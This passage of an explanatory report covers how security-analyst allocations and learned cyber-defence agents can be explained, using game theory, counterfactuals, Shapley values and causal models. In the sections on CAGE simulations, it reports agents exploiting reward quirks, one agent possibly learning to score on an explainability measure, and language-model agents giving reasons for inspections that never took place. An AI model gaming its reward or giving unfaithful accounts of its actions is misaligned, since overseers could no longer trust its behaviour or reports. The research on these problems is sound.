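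They prove that the averages can always be carried out under two conditions. Each checking time must divide the period evenly, as a half or a third does, and each category must contain at least as many alerts as all the analysts together could check. The headquarters case satisfies both, since a check takes half a shift and each system has four alerts for only two checks.

In general, finding the best policy that an SOC can carry out is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case in reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This is true even with one analyst, because fitting whole alerts of different lengths into a shift is like packing items of different sizes into a bag. With several analysts, the problem stays NP-hard even when all the numbers involved are small. It becomes easy if each analyst takes the same time over every type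 of alert.

The researchers avoid this by capping how many alerts of each type an analyst may take. An analyst who needs the whole period for a severe alert and half of it for a minor one could be capped at one severe alert and no minor ones, or at two minor alerts and no severe ones. If the caps are whole numbers that fit into the period, the program's averages can always be carried out. The software then searches for the best set of caps. A shortcut that tries only caps close to the original, uncapped solution ran up to 100 times faster with five analysts and lost less than 1% in quality. It took about 40 seconds for 100 systems and ten analysts.

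The shortcut makes the allocation slightly harder to explain. If someone asks why a particular analyst never gets severe alerts, part of the answer may be that the software tried a limited number of caps and used the best it found.

### Analysts who are still busy

The game above treats periods separately and assumes that every analyst is free at the start of each one. In *Allocating Security Analysts to Cyber Alerts Using Markov Games*, Dunstatter, Guirguis and Tahsini link the periods. Their model records how many hours each analyst will remain busy, so [0, 2, 1] means the first analyst is free now, the second will be free in two hours and the third in one. It also gives the attacker a budget, which represents how much exposure the attacker will risk.

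Let M be the immediate payoff when the situation is s, the attacker does a and the defender does d. The software scores that combination as

$$Q(s,a,d)=M_s(a,d)+\delta\sum_{s'}\sum_{\theta'}\Pr(\theta')\,T(s,a,d,s')\,V(s'),$$

where s′ is the next situation, T(s,a,d,s′) the probability of reaching it, V(s′) its value and θ′ the next batch of alerts. The factor δ, slightly below one, makes later payoffs count for less. The value of each situation is what the defender can guarantee against the worst attack, so the software calculates V and Q repeatedly until they settle.

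Dunstatter and colleagues tested this with five analysts. High alerts took six hours and were worth 100 points, medium ones took three hours and were worth 20, and low ones took an hour and were worth 5. Over 100 rounds against the strongest attacker, the defender who planned ahead lost 223 points on average. One who always took the highest alerts lost 330, and one who solved each hour's game on its own lost 364. But planning for the strongest attacker can give worse results against a different one. In a ten-hour version with an attacker who simply went for the highest alerts, the defender who always took the highest alerts gained 127 points, while the one who planned ahead lost 49.

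These policies are harder to explain than the original game's because they often leave an analyst idle while alerts are waiting, in case something worse arrives within the hour. It would then be false to say that an alert waited because nobody was available. The real reason would be the possibility of alerts that did not yet exist. Dunstatter and colleagues accept that real SOCs would want everybody working, and suggest giving the reserved analysts work they can drop at once.

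A different line of research leaves out the attacker. Chen, Duncklee and colleagues (2022), in *PCAM*, schedule analysts' shifts, breaks and meals from past data. They used 44 days of alerts from Dartmouth College, about 8.1 million in all, of which the college's analysts judged 0.27% to be true. The schedule minimises

$$\sum_j \max\Bigl\{0,\;TA_j-\sum_i v_{i,j}\,c_i\Bigr\},$$

where TA_j is the expected number of true alerts in ten-minute slot j, c_i is the number of alerts analyst i can handle in a slot, and v_{i,j} is 1 if that analyst is working then and 0 otherwise. Anyone can follow the reason for the result: on weekdays, true alerts at Dartmouth peaked between noon and three, so that is when the college needed the most analysts. But the formula counts only true alerts against the analysts' time, which amounts to assuming that a classifier has already removed the false ones. The schedule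 is also predictable, so an attacker who learned it could choose a thinly staffed hour.

### Justifying the policy and the draw

Suppose the manager who pays for the two-system SOC asks why it accepts a loss of 3.6. The answer is that the analyst has time for only two checks. In the language of optimisation, capacity is the binding constraint, and its shadow price is the improvement that one more unit would bring. With k checks per shift, and as long as both systems get some of them, the loss is

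$$L=4.8-0.6k,$$

so a third check would cut the loss from 3.6 to 3.0. This is a good explanation because it names the obstacle and says what removing it is worth.

A shadow price holds only near the current solution. A third check would reduce the loss by 0.6, but losing one of the current two would raise it by 0.9, to 4.5, because the SOC would abandon the branch altogether with a single check. The shadow price is also per attack, not per shift. If each unit of loss is $100,000 and the SOC expects five attacks a year, a third check in every shift is worth about $300,000 a year. The model doesn't include the expected number of attacks, so that number must come from another source.

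The linear program also assigns a weight to each possible attack. The weights add up to one and can be read as how often the most troublesome opponent would choose each attack, which here is 40% for headquarters and 60% for the branch. The branch gets the larger weight even though it is the less valuable target, because a less frequent threat would not justify taking checks away from headquarters. In a large network, many attacks would have a weight of zero, and listing the others would show which threats shaped the policy.

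The branch manager has a different complaint, that the branch gets only 0.4 checks per shift. The loss from a breach there is set at 4. If that figure were 3 or less, the branch would get no checks, because the loss at headquarters is 3 even when headquarters gets both. If it were 6, the same as at headquarters, the branch would get one of the two checks on average. The manager can dispute the figure of 4, and that is probably the most useful objection because the rest follows from it by arithmetic.

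Suppose that an attacker breaks into the branch and that the analyst never opened the alert. The SOC can defend the policy on the grounds that the alert had a 10% chance of being checked and that always putting the branch first would have exposed headquarters to a loss of 6. But it can't give a further reason why this alert went unchecked when another branch alert, identical in every respect the model includes, was checked the previous day. A random draw decided that. If an explanation tool gave some other reason, such as the alert's slightly lower score, the explanation would be plausible but unfaithful.

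The SOC can still show that it did not rig the draw. Over 100 shifts, the analyst would be expected to check about 160 of 400 headquarters alerts and 40 of 400 branch alerts, and an auditor can compare the records with those figures. The SOC could also deposit each shift's random numbers with a third party beforehand, so that nobody could alter them after an incident.

### What a published policy tells an attacker

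An organisation that explains its policy to auditors, customers and branch managers must expect attackers to learn it too. In this model, that does no harm, because the calculation already assumes that the attacker knows the policy. Schlenker and colleagues point out that in a zero-sum game the best policy is the same even if the attacker chooses without seeing it. An attacker who reads that the SOC checks 40% of headquarters alerts and 10% of branch alerts has an expected gain of 3.6 from either target.

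The assumption covers the probabilities, though, and not the result of the draw. Suppose the attacker learns at the start of each shift how many alerts the analyst will take from each system. When both checks go to headquarters, the attacker picks the branch and causes a loss of 4. When each system gets one check, the attacker picks headquarters and causes a loss of 4.5. The average is

$$0.6\times4+0.4\times4.5=4.2,$$

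which is worse than the loss of 4 from always checking headquarters. A SOC that randomises and then leaks the draw would have done better with the predictable rule.

Real attackers also differ from the one in the model, which is assumed to value each system exactly as much as the defender does (the zero-sum assumption). A thief who only wants the branch's customer records would benefit from knowing that nine in ten alerts there go unchecked. Anyone who knows the two percentages can also work out how the organisation values its systems. The chances of escaping a check are 0.6 at headquarters and 0.9 at the branch, and since the policy equalises the losses, the branch must be worth two-thirds as much as headquarters.

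An attacker might also change the number of alerts, which the model takes from historical averages. If they trigger four harmless extra alerts at headquarters and the SOC keeps using the same draw, the chance of checking any one alert there falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the loss from an attack there is 4.8. Recalculating the draw with the new alert counts reduces the loss only to 4.5. Publishing how the policy works and why the SOC randomises is therefore safer than publishing the percentages. Auditors can see the percentages and past draws in confidence.

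### Which change would alter the allocation?

The branch manager's thresholds are counterfactual explanations, but they differ from the kind that Wachter and colleagues devised for classifiers. A classifier gives one output for each input. An allocation comes from a search for the best plan, and there may be several equally good plans. Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*, therefore distinguish three kinds of counterfactual. They start from a linear program

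$$\min\; c^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad Ax\ge b,\; x\ge 0,$$

in which c holds the costs, and A and b define the constraints. The person asking says which of these figures may change and describes a set D of acceptable plans. The search then looks for the smallest change that meets one of these conditions:

- A weak counterfactual makes at least one of the best plans acceptable.
- A strong counterfactual makes every best plan acceptable.
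- A relative counterfactual makes some acceptable plan possible at no more than α times the present cost. That plan need not be the best one.

Suppose the branch manager wants one of the two checks on average, and only the loss at headquarters may change. That loss would have to fall from 6 to 4. The two systems would then be equally valuable, and an even split would be the only best policy, so this change is both a weak and a strong counterfactual.

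A relative counterfactual with α = 1 needs a smaller change. If the loss at headquarters were 4.8, an even split would give a loss of 3.6, no more than the SOC loses now. But a manager who expected the SOC to choose an even split in that case would be wrong, because the SOC could reduce the loss to about 3.3 by giving the branch 0.73 checks.

Weak and strong counterfactuals can differ when several plans are equally good. Suppose a SOC doesn't randomise and always checks the alerts with the highest possible losses. Raising the branch's loss to exactly 6 gives only a weak counterfactual, because checking a branch alert would be one of several equally good plans and the branch might still get no check. Any loss above 6 would guarantee a check, which makes it a strong counterfactual, but there is no smallest number above 6 and so no smallest strong counterfactual. Kurtz and colleagues think gaps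 of this kind probably caused their trouble computing weak and strong counterfactuals. Changing the solver's settings could produce very different answers, and some failed a later check.

The main example comes from planning food aid, where the program finds the cheapest basket that meets people's nutritional needs. In a reduced version with two suppliers, the program bought everything from the first. The second wanted to know what price cuts would let her sell at least 100 grams of beans and 250 grams of rice. The relative counterfactual was to cut her wheat price from 500 to 29, but the program then bought only wheat from her. The weak counterfactual was to cut her bean price from 1,434 to 150 and her rice price from 1,336 to 75, but the program still bought everything from her competitor because the two plans tied. The software found no strong counterfactual within two hours.

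In a larger version of the problem, the software found relative counterfactuals in seconds but couldn't always find the best weak or strong ones within an hour. Kurtz and colleagues therefore recommend relative counterfactuals for large problems. These are faster to find because they don't require that the software would choose the plan, but whether it would is usually what the person asking wants to know.

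They also recommend what-if analysis, which takes less computation because it solves the original problem only once more. It forces the desired plan and reports how much the loss would rise. For the branch, guaranteeing one check per shift would raise the loss from 3.6 to 4.5. The analysis also lets the manager see who would be worse off under the change, which the counterfactual leaves out.

### Counterfactuals for whole-number choices

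Many security decisions, such as whether to buy a monitoring tool, cannot be split into fractions or made by random draw. *Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments* (2017) first solves a game for each security control (a protective measure such as a firewall). It then treats the choice among controls as a knapsack problem, where the goal is to find the most valuable set of items that fits within a budget.

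Explaining such choices takes far more computing. Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems*, prove that deciding whether a weak or strong counterfactual exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even if only one constraint may change. This is one level above NP-complete problems, whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Checking a proposed counterfactual means solving the original problem again, and that problem may itself be NP-hard.

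The researchers tested their exact method on 960 small problems with 10 to 40 items, allowing each figure to change by up to 5%. The method found the best counterfactual in 668 cases and showed 250 as having none within that range. It had not finished the other 42, all with 30 or 40 items, after ten hours. It did better on some larger routing problems in which only a small part could change, finding weak counterfactuals for 22 of 44 in an average of 15 seconds.

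In one of their examples, the task is to choose the cheapest items whose weights add up to at least 2,358. If the items are security controls and the weights are units of protection, this means reaching a required level of protection at the lowest price. Out of ten controls, numbered 0 to 9, the best choice is 1, 2 and 7, at a price of 2,701. The explanation for leaving out control 0 is the smallest change that would guarantee its selection, which is to reduce the protection from control 1 by 9 units, from control 2 by 5 and from control 7 by 30. Together the three would then provide 2,357 units, one too few, and the cheapest choice would become 0, 1, 2 and 6.

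That explanation is correct, but it doesn't much help the supplier of control 0, who can't make the competing products worse. The supplier needs a counterfactual in which only the price of control 0 may change. On the same figures, cutting that price from 235 to 137 would tie with the current choice, and cutting it to 136 would beat it. An explanation of an allocation should therefore state which figures were allowed to change, ideally ones the reader can influence or dispute.

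Since exact answers take so long, Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten (2026), in *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization*, look for good approximate ones. Their method works as follows:

1. Generate many altered versions of the problem's figures, moving further from the real ones until at least one version turns out to be a counterfactual.
2. Test each version by solving it twice, once freely and once with the desired outcome forced. If the best values match, the version is a weak counterfactual.
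3. Train a decision tree to tell counterfactuals from the rest. Each question in the tree asks whether a particular choice of items would still meet the constraints.
4. For each endpoint of the tree that promises counterfactuals, calculate the figures closest to the real ones.
5. Test these candidates as in step 2, and search nearby for closer ones.

The method uses the tree to search, and the person who asked the question sees only the final change in the figures. On 125 problems that both methods could solve, the tree method took a median of 21 seconds, compared with 989 for the exact method. Its median change was about 3% larger. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the tree method could use fractional figures while the exact method was limited to whole numbers. Out of 159 problems, the tree method and the simpler alternatives tested with it missed 13 counterfactuals that the exact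 method found, and found two that the exact method missed. So if the tree method finds nothing, a SOC can't tell a rejected supplier that no change would have helped.

Twenty-one seconds is fast enough when a manager questions a yearly budget, but it would be too slow for explaining why each of several thousand alerts was not checked, and these problems had at most 40 items. Shadow prices and what-if analysis are more realistic for daily allocation. Goerigk and colleagues question, though, whether sensitivity analysis, which includes shadow prices, explains enough. It shows how the best plan responds to a change in the figures, but the reader must still work out which change would produce the outcome they wanted.

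### Dividing credit among security controls

After choosing a set of controls, an organisation may want to know how much each one contributes. *Explainable Security Investment* (Ho, Zhang and Brucker, 2026) addresses this question because existing methods can find the best investment, but security teams struggle to explain it to non-technical colleagues. The Shapley value is an obvious candidate for measuring each control's contribution, since it would divide the total reduction in risk among the controls just as SHAP divides a score among features.

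Ho and colleagues judged ordinary Shapley values unsuitable because of what happens when controls are combined. The relevant quantity is the Harsanyi dividend, the part of a group's worth that its members and smaller subgroups don't already account for. If v is the reduction in expected loss, and having no controls reduces it by nothing, the dividend of a pair is

$$\Delta(i,j)=v(\{i,j\})-v(\{i\})-v(\{j\}).$$

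*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) explains that the Shapley value divides each group's dividend equally among its members. In the login example, the 50 points that appeared only when a foreign login and a new device occurred together were a positive dividend.

Security controls often overlap, which makes the dividend negative. Suppose an email filter alone would cut expected losses by 50, staff training alone by 40, and the two together by 60, since both stop many of the same fraudulent emails. The dividend is 60 − 50 − 40 = −30. Splitting it equally reduces the filter's share from 50 to 35 and the training's from 40 to 25. A board member who sees "−30" next to the combination could easily think the controls interfere with each other, even though having both cuts losses more than having either alone.

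Ho and colleagues object that negative values appear where they shouldn't and make the results hard to interpret. Their alternative measure combines two factors that capture each control's marginal impact. It guarantees that the dividend won't be negative when combining groups of controls significantly increases security.

The objection is stronger against the dividends than against the Shapley values. As long as adding a control never increases risk, every control's Shapley value is zero or more, as in the example. The negative dividend also means that the organisation is paying twice for some of the same protection, which a budget-holder should know. A measure that is never negative is easier to present, but somebody would have to report the overlap separately.

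Both measures are slow to compute. As with SHAP, the number of combinations grows quickly, and here finding the value of each may require solving another game. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022) proves that, in its own game about sharing security costs, no algorithm can calculate a player's Shapley value in polynomial time unless P = NP. Ho and colleagues report that their approximation is much faster and has little effect on the explanation.

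Like the login's shares, a control's Shapley value does not measure the effect of removing it. The training has a Shapley value of 25, but the loss from cancelling it would be only 10. Someone deciding whether to renew the training needs the second figure.

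## Can the choices of a learned cyber-defence agent be explained?

The allocation software described so far follows hand-written formulas, so people can trace its choices to the analysts' capacity and the assumed losses. Some researchers want software that also responds to the intrusion, choosing step by step which machine to inspect, isolate or restore. They usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that lead to more reward over time. The resulting policy, which turns what the agent observes into an action, is usually a neural network, so nobody can read it directly.

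Agents can't practise on a live company network, so they train in simulators. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) say in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that they know of no response policy learned this way that is in production use. Almost all the evidence for these agents comes from simulations and small test networks.

### Learning to defend a simulated factory

CAGE 2, a public competition, simulates a manufacturing plant's network of 13 machines, or hosts. These are five user hosts, three enterprise servers, the defender's own machine, three operational hosts and an operational server that the plant depends on. Firewalls force an attacker to go through the user hosts and then the enterprise servers to reach the operational server.

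At each step the agent receives 52 bits, four for each host. Two bits describe suspicious activity, such as a scan or an attempted break-in, and two describe the access the attacker seems to have. The agent then picks one of 145 actions, most of which combine a type of action with a host:

- **Analyse** inspects a host.
- **Remove** ends malicious processes, but fails if the attacker has administrator access.
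- **Restore** returns a host to a clean state and interrupts its work.
- **Decoy** sets up a fake service to lure the attacker.

The agent can also monitor the network or do nothing. CAGE 2 has no action for isolating a host, though the later CAGE 4 lets agents block traffic between parts of the network.

The reward is never positive:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Attacker has administrator access to a user or operational host | −0.1 per step |
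| Attacker has administrator access to a server | −1 per step |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | −10 |
| Agent restores any host | −1 |

Most of the agents discussed here learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The agent plays many games, choosing actions at random according to its current probabilities. PPO then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the agent's average in that situation and lowers the others, limiting the size of each update. Foley, Wang and colleagues trained their agents for 10 million steps in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

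The competition adds up an agent's rewards against three attackers in games of 30, 50 and 100 steps, as *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes. The B-line attacker has the network's layout and heads straight for the operational server. The Meander attacker has to explore, and the third attacker does nothing.

### Why explaining one action requires a forecast

An agent trained this way may accept a cost now to avoid a larger one later. Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Black Box*, give the standard formula for the value of taking action a in situation s:

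$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right].$$

Here r_t is the reward t steps from now, and γ makes later rewards count for slightly less. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over everything that might happen next.

Suppose the attacker has administrator access to a user host. Restoring the host loses the agent 1 point now, while leaving it loses 0.1 points per step. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, these penalties alone justify restoring only if the attacker would otherwise keep the host for at least 11 steps. But the attacker could also use the host to get closer to the operational server. A disruption ten steps from now would lose about 9 points after discounting, so a 12% chance of preventing one would be enough on its own to justify restoring the host.

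A list of the bits that influenced the choice to restore is an incomplete explanation because it omits that forecast. PPO trains a second network to predict future reward, but its output is a single number, which could represent many minor compromises or a small risk of one disaster. The forecast also depends on the agent's later actions, since restoring a host achieves little if the agent then leaves the attacker on the machine next to it.

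### Which observations the agent uses

Foley and colleagues divided the observations of their trained CAGE 2 agents into three groups of features: the attacker's access, the attacker's scans, and whether the agent's previous action succeeded. They removed each group in turn and measured the change in reward. As a further check, they applied SHAP, the attribution method from the login example, to the agents' networks and observations.

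In the SHAP results, information on access ranked first and information on scans second for every agent. One agent, trained against Meander, normally lost about 18 points per game. It lost 781 when information on access was removed and 45 when information on scans was removed.

Foley and colleagues wanted to find out whether the agents were defending the network or pursuing some unintended objective. They take the importance of access as a sign that the agents are aware they need to remove attackers. This claims too much, because an agent exploiting a loophole in the reward would probably also need to know where the attacker was.

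The rankings also did not show which agents would fail against an unfamiliar attacker. An agent trained against B-line lost 13 points per game to B-line but 270 to Meander. The agent trained against Meander lost 18 points per game to Meander and only 25 to B-line. Yet both agents relied most on access and then on scans.

### What the agent does over thousands of games

Another approach is to record everything an agent does and count what worked. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* for the agents that finished first and third in CAGE 2. They ran 9,000 games with each agent and logged both sides' actions and the true state of each host, which the agent never sees in full.

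The winning agent, from a Cardiff University team, used Remove for about 56% of its actions. But only 0.26% of its actions were Removes on a host where the attacker had the limited access that Remove can clear, so fewer than one Remove in 200 could have worked. The agent probably repeated Remove whenever it had no successful break-in to deal with because the reward table gives that action no penalty.

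Between 65% and 70% of Restore actions were used on hosts where Remove would have worked just as well without the penalty. Some of these may have been reasonable precautions, because the agent's observations were imperfect. Decoys were much more effective, blocking up to 94% of the break-ins that would have immediately given the attacker privileged access.

This method doesn't explain why the agent restored a particular server at a particular step. The tests of the method compared actions with the simulator's record of the truth, but didn't measure whether the summaries helped anybody predict or correct an agent. Even so, the method revealed more about these agents than attribution did, because it measured what their actions achieved.

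### Watching an agent learn

The multi-layer framework of Goel and colleagues follows the agent during training. They built it for attacker agents in CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's network simulator. They expect it to extend to defenders but have not tested this.

One layer tracks strategy. It divides an attack into early and late phases by the share of the network compromised, and shows how the agent's behaviour changes between them. The other layer tracks the value the agent assigns to each action, along with the temporal-difference error

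$$\delta=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a).$$

This is the gap between the agent's initial estimate of an action's value and its revised estimate one step later, in the new situation s′. Large errors that persist suggest that learning is unstable. The framework also records which past experiences most influence training.

Goel and colleagues tested the framework on networks of 12 to 500 machines and judged it by whether these signals exposed problems in learning. They found that replaying the most surprising experiences more often, a technique meant to speed up learning, could make learning worse on large networks, which the total reward did not reveal. They acknowledge that they have not yet tested the framework with practitioners. It could help a developer fix a training run, but it would be of little use to an analyst who wants to know why a server has just gone offline.

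Other researchers want explanations to constrain the agent. *DeepXplain* (2026) argues that existing systems don't make learned policies fit interpretable evidence. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses interpretability signals both in training and to decide whether to allow an action. This could block actions that nobody can justify, but an agent rewarded for explainable actions might learn to score well on the explainability measure without defending any better.

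### Good defence or a quirk of the simulator?

An explanation can accurately describe a policy that only makes sense inside the simulator. Foley and colleagues, for example, studied the two active attackers in CAGE 2 and wrote a rule to tell them apart. If the attacker scans two different hosts in the first four steps, it is Meander. The rule is easy to understand and was right in all 1,000 games, but it works because the simulator has only two active attackers, and a real intruder need not behave like either.

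The reward is another source of quirks. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, compared CAGE 2's standard reward with a much simpler one that gives one point for each step in which no machine is compromised and the attacker is still among the user hosts. They trained 25 agents with each reward, ran them against B-line in a cleaned-up version of the simulator, and counted compromises that occurred during a step as well as those still present at its end.

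| Average result | Standard reward | Simple reward |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised machines per step | 1.41 | 1.29 |
| Privileged access to enterprise hosts, per game | 21.80 | 1.31 |
| Privileged access to user hosts, per game | 4.20 | 20.64 |
| Disruptions of the operational server, per game | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Restores of enterprise hosts, per game | 57.36 | 3.01 |
| Restores of user hosts, per game | 16.31 | 62.93 |

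The standard reward explains much of the behaviour of agents trained on it. Restoring an enterprise server carries the same penalty as leaving it compromised for one step, while restoring a user host carries the same penalty as leaving it compromised for ten. The agents therefore tended to leave the user hosts and fight the attacker for the enterprise servers. Bates and colleagues suggest that these agents may be sacrificing enterprise hosts to keep the attacker stuck near the target, which they call untenable in a real network. It would be correct to say that such an agent restored a server because the attacker had got in, but this explanation would omit that the policy repeatedly let attackers get that far.

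Bates and colleagues' CAGE results are more mixed than their conclusion that simple rewards produce better and less risky defenders. Agents trained with the simple reward let the attacker disrupt the operational server about nine times as often as the standard agents did, and their worst 5% of results were worse. A plant manager might well prefer the standard agents. As with the branch office's loss figure, the useful thing to debate is how much each kind of harm matters.

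A policy that is optimal in a simulator can be unworkable on a real network. In Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator that Bates and colleagues also used, agents trained with a simple reward restored a machine on all 100 steps of every game when the attacker always moved first. This was the best possible play under those rules, but no organisation could work while its software continually rebuilt its computers. When the researchers randomised who moved first, in both training and testing, the average number of compromised machines rose from 0.90 to 6.91.

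The most detailed evidence comes from the audit of CAGE 4 by Rice and colleagues, published in November 2026. In CAGE 4, a team of five agents defends a larger network for 500 steps, and actions take time, with a Restore taking five steps. If an agent receives a new command while it is busy, the simulator discards the command without an error message but still deducts one point if it was a Restore. The reward tables in the documentation don't list the penalty for Restores.

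KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders that other researchers use for comparison, avoid the problem by checking whether an agent is busy. When Rice and colleagues switched that check off, H-MARL's average score fell from −136.43 to −282.41, although it carried out the same actions at every step of all 100 games. KEEP lost 99.58 points, almost entirely because of the penalty. An explanation method would therefore have found no worse decisions behind H-MARL's lower score.

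The Restore penalty also matters when the defenders run normally. It makes up 41.4% of KEEP's loss and accounts for 40.3 of the 50.89 points between KEEP and H-MARL. Most of H-MARL's lead therefore comes from ordering fewer Restores. Real restores have drawbacks too, so ordering fewer may be better, but the size of the lead depends on a penalty that the simulator's designers chose.

KEEP's choices are also partly random, because it draws each action according to the probabilities its network assigns. Rice and colleagues attribute 88.9% of the variation between its game scores to these draws and their consequences. When KEEP always took its most probable action, it lost 552 points per game instead of 187, so the policy seems to work partly because of the randomness. As with the randomised allocation of alerts, a faithful explanation of one action may have to end by stating that the action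 was selected at random according to those probabilities.

The audit also tested how often KEEP restored the right machine. It did so 45.6% of the time if "right" means that the attacker was there, and 71.6% of the time if it means that KEEP had seen an alert about the machine since last cleaning it. The second figure may be somewhat too high, because the reconstruction used to calculate it could count traces of the agent's own actions as alerts. Even so, the explanation "it restored this machine because of an alert" would often be true of a machine with no attacker on it.

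To tell good defence from a quirk of the simulator, researchers have to compare the agent's actions with the true state of the network, then change the simulator's rules and check which results still hold. When Rice and colleagues tested KEEP against a more destructive attacker, its loss rose about sixfold, to 1,116 points.

### Agents that state their reasons

Unlike a PPO policy, an agent built on a language model can give a reason with every action. Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, tested such agents in CAGE 4. At each step the model read a description of the agent's observations and returned an action and a reason.

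A team running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, averaged −2,547 points. A team of trained agents based on KEEP averaged −493 and chose its actions about 104 times faster. Against one attacker, the language-model team scored worse than having no defenders. These results come from only two games per experiment, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the gap is a poor guide to current models. The comparison was also uneven because the trained agents had learned from the reward, while the language model's prompt never mentioned the reward. The prompt also described the Restore action as disruptive, which may be why the language model avoided it.

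To study the reasons, Castro and colleagues took 499 from one game played by o3-mini, another OpenAI model, and sorted them into four groups:

- In 202 cases there was no suspicious activity, so the agent set up decoys or inspected machines as a precaution.
- In 103 cases it responded to repeated low-level alerts or to warnings from other agents.
- In 93 cases an earlier action had failed, and it investigated why.
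- In 101 cases a decoy was still being set up, and it ordered an inspection in the meantime.

Castro and colleagues saw a structured defensive strategy in these reasons. But Rice and colleagues point out that CAGE 4 discards commands sent to a busy agent, so the last group of reasons, a fifth of the total, appears to justify inspections that never took place. Some other reasons were wrong. The model attributed one agent's message to another and sometimes changed the meaning of an action. Reading the reasons exposed these mistakes, but it could not establish that the reasons had produced the actions, and Castro and colleagues did not test that.

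The trained policy gave no reasons, so people had to infer them from its actions, and they could infer wrongly. Castro and colleagues described KEEP as passive because it seemed to choose Sleep so often. According to the audit, KEEP cannot choose Sleep, and the simulator's log shows Sleep when an agent is busy with an earlier action. At least some of the time KEEP appeared passive, it was probably still carrying out an earlier action.

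A policy trained by combining the two approaches still cannot explain its choices. In *Ask the Expert* (2026), a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, guides PPO agents in CAGE 1 and CAGE 2 through a small bonus added to the reward during training. Any reason for the model's advice would help explain the training, but the trained policy might choose the same action for a different reason.

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, come closer to providing the forecast that a full explanation needs. They trained a fairly small language model on 68,000 incidents paired with responses and step-by-step reasoning. For a new incident, the model proposes several actions, predicts the outcome of each, and selects the one with the shortest expected recovery time. On logs from published incidents, it performed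 about as well as PPO, which needed separate training for each incident, and its recovery times were up to 22% shorter than those of larger general-purpose models then available.

The method is meant to filter out hallucinated actions, which Hammar and colleagues define as those that seem plausible but are incorrect or unrelated to the incident. They prove that, under certain assumptions, more planning time can make such actions as rare as desired. However, the same model proposes the actions and predicts their results, so a mistaken belief about the network could affect both. An operator can still compare a prediction, such as "this will contain the attack", with what happens next. A reason for restoring a server, such as "the attacker had access to this server", does not let the operator test the decision in this way.

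## Does an important feature cause the outcome?

A forecast such as "this will contain the attack" is a causal claim, because it predicts the effect of an action. An analyst may also read a feature attribution causally, assuming that changing the feature that contributed most to a server's risk score would make the server safer. That assumption can be wrong even when the model is accurate and the attribution is faithful.

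### A missing patch and a traffic spike

Suppose that half of an organisation's servers lack a security patch. Over a year, attackers breach 40% of the unpatched servers and 10% of the patched ones, or 25% of all servers. A spike in outgoing traffic follows 90% of breaches, because the attackers copy data out. Similar spikes occur on 5% of unbreached servers.

A structural causal model turns this story into equations, one for each variable. As Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, define it, each equation calculates a variable from its direct causes and a random noise term, the noise terms are independent of one another, and no variable can be its own indirect cause. Let U be 1 for an unpatched server, B be 1 for a breach and T be 1 for a traffic spike. Then

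$$\begin{aligned}
U&=\mathbf 1[\varepsilon_U<0.5],\\
B&=\mathbf 1[\varepsilon_B<0.1+0.3\,U],\\
T&=\mathbf 1[\varepsilon_T<0.05+0.85\,B],
\end{aligned}$$

where each ε is a random number between 0 and 1, and each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives the causal graph, U → B → T.

An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. If the SOC throttles outgoing traffic so that no spike can occur, T = 0 replaces the third equation. The equation for B doesn't contain T, so the probability of a breach is still 0.25. It would also be 0.25 if the SOC forced a spike on every server. Patching every server sets U = 0 and gives a breach probability of 0.1. If every server were unpatched, the probability would be 0.4, so patching lowers it by 0.3.

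Observing a spike is very different from forcing one:

$$P(B\mid T=1)=\frac{0.25\times0.9}{0.25\times0.9+0.75\times0.05}\approx0.86,\qquad P(B\mid T=0)\approx0.03.$$

The best possible predictor, given both features, would produce these scores:

| | No spike | Spike |
|---|---|---|
| Patched | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Unpatched | 0.07 | 0.92 |

An unpatched server with a spike scores 0.92, 0.67 above the average of 0.25. Shapley values attribute about 0.57 of that rise to the spike and 0.11 to the missing patch. This correctly explains the predictor, and an analyst looking for breaches that have already happened should look at spikes first. But a manager who used the same ranking to choose a defence would throttle the traffic. That would lower the predictor's scores to 0.07 or less and remove the organisation's best warning sign, while attackers would still breach a quarter of the servers.

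Changing one input and scoring the server again doesn't reveal the problem, because removing the spike from the input does cut the score from 0.92 to 0.07. In some SHAP software, the calculation is called "interventional", but it changes the model's inputs, not the servers. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions become causal only under assumptions that are "rarely stated and even more rarely satisfied".

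### Where attribution and causal effect disagree

Whether a feature's attribution is misleading depends on the feature's position in the causal graph. In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) generated data from five small causal structures, with 50 random versions of each, and compared each feature's true effect with its SHAP value in a tree-based predictor. This table reports their numbers and adds security examples as illustrations.

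| Position of the feature | Security example | True effect | SHAP | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | A missing patch that lets attackers in | 1.33 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Shares a cause with the outcome | An expired certificate on a neglected server | 0 | 0.07 | Yes, if the model also sees the neglect |
| Cause that works through a mediator | A missing patch that gives attackers administrator access, which they use to steal data | 1.08 | 0.08 | No |
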